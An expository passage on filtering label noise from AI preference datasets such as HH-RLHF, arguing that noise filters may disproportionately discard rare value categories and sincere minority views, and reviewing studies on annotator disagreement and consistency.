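A filter that removes a small share of a dataset can remove much of its material on a rare subject. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified 6,501 HH-RLHF examples by hand according to the main value involved.

| Value | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Seeking practical information | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
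| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 3.1% |

They then trained a classifier on these examples and ran it on the whole dataset, where it labelled only 1.76% as justice and rights. That would be about 2,800 training pairs, a smaller share than the 2% of labels that look like flips in the worked example.

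These figures describe what the conversations are about, not which values people preferred. The classifier found justice and rights in 1.76% of chosen examples and the same share of rejected ones, and the other published shares are also nearly identical between the two groups. Both versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are the same until the final response, and the classifier could read only the first 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, so in longer conversations it never reached the part that differs.

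Pairs in the rare categories may still be especially likely to be filtered out. For justice and rights, Obi and colleagues give examples that include a user who wants to buy a slave and another who sees nothing wrong with hitting a dog. A model should refuse such requests, and Fujisawa and colleagues kept finding requests of this kind among the labels they removed. Running the classifier on the removed and the remaining pairs would show whether the filter removes more from some categories than from others.

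### When disagreement is worth discarding

Much of what a filter removes is no loss. If people split over whether an answer should have headings, a model that learns only the majority's taste will annoy some users but won't misrepresent anyone's morals. Some labels are also backwards. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, had people check the labels their process reversed. People agreed with 92% of the reversals when two reward models chose them together, and with 57% when a single older model did.

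This agreement can't prove the original labels were mistakes, since people would approve 80% of the reversals even in the worked example. But the 92% agreement rate suggests that, on average, only about 8% of people shared the original view, so reversing those labels probably discarded few real preferences.

An unstable answer is also poor evidence of what someone values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or discounting answers from people who have no view, but they don't assume that every unstable answer comes from such a person. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference. They found that inconsistent ratings of value-laden content came mostly from people forming a view on the spot, and they think these ratings still carry some information.

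Excluding inconsistent people can also make the verdicts stricter. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing them might be an improvement, or the gap might partly reflect the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

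To tell a firm minority view from unstable answers, one has to ask the same people twice, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows. An 80:20 split has at least three possible explanations:

- A fifth of people firmly hold the minority view.
- Everyone leans towards the majority's response but picks the other one a fifth of the time.
- Sixty percent of people prefer the majority's response and the rest have no view, so they pick at random.

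If each person were asked twice, 0% would change their answer in the first case, 32% in the second and 20% in the third. Letting people decline to choose would also reveal the 40% in the third case who have no view. There is no minority to protect in that case, and discarding the dissenting labels removes a real point of view only in the first.

The most direct defence of discounting is that a single model has to give some answer. In *Robust Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the *RE-PO* paper, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) accept that many disagreements are legitimate, but argue that they are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm learning one collective preference. If their method rates an annotator as 90% reliable and the model gives one of that annotator's labels a 2% chance, the push towards that label falls from DPO's 0.98 to 0.14. *When Preferences Diverge*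 (2025), a paper on image generation, goes further by counting mistaken labels among "minority preferences" and trying to align training with the general public.

This is a reasonable position when two answers exclude each other and the developer wants the more popular one. But many prompts allow a third answer. A model can ask what the user meant, describe both views, or refuse if a substantial group thinks it should. To train any of these responses, a developer needs to know that people disagree. So it isn't safe to discard sincere minority views along with errors, even though both may affect a majority vote in the same way. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can select one acceptable answer and suppress the others.

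No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained language models with and without a noise filter and then measured how well each reflected the views of a known minority. Oh and colleagues come close with their contradicted test labels, but they tested reward models and could not separate national differences from mistakes. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares how models behave when trained on ratings combined in different ways, from seeking consensus to preserving disagreement, but it does not test whether to discard a single label that a model contradicts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies disagreement in hate speech labels and only draws a parallel with preference training.

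Such a study would need a record of who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release each annotator's preferences separately and to collect information about the annotators. It cites a finding that, after 2022, reports on major models almost stopped describing annotators' backgrounds. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the labels a filter discards come mostly from one group.
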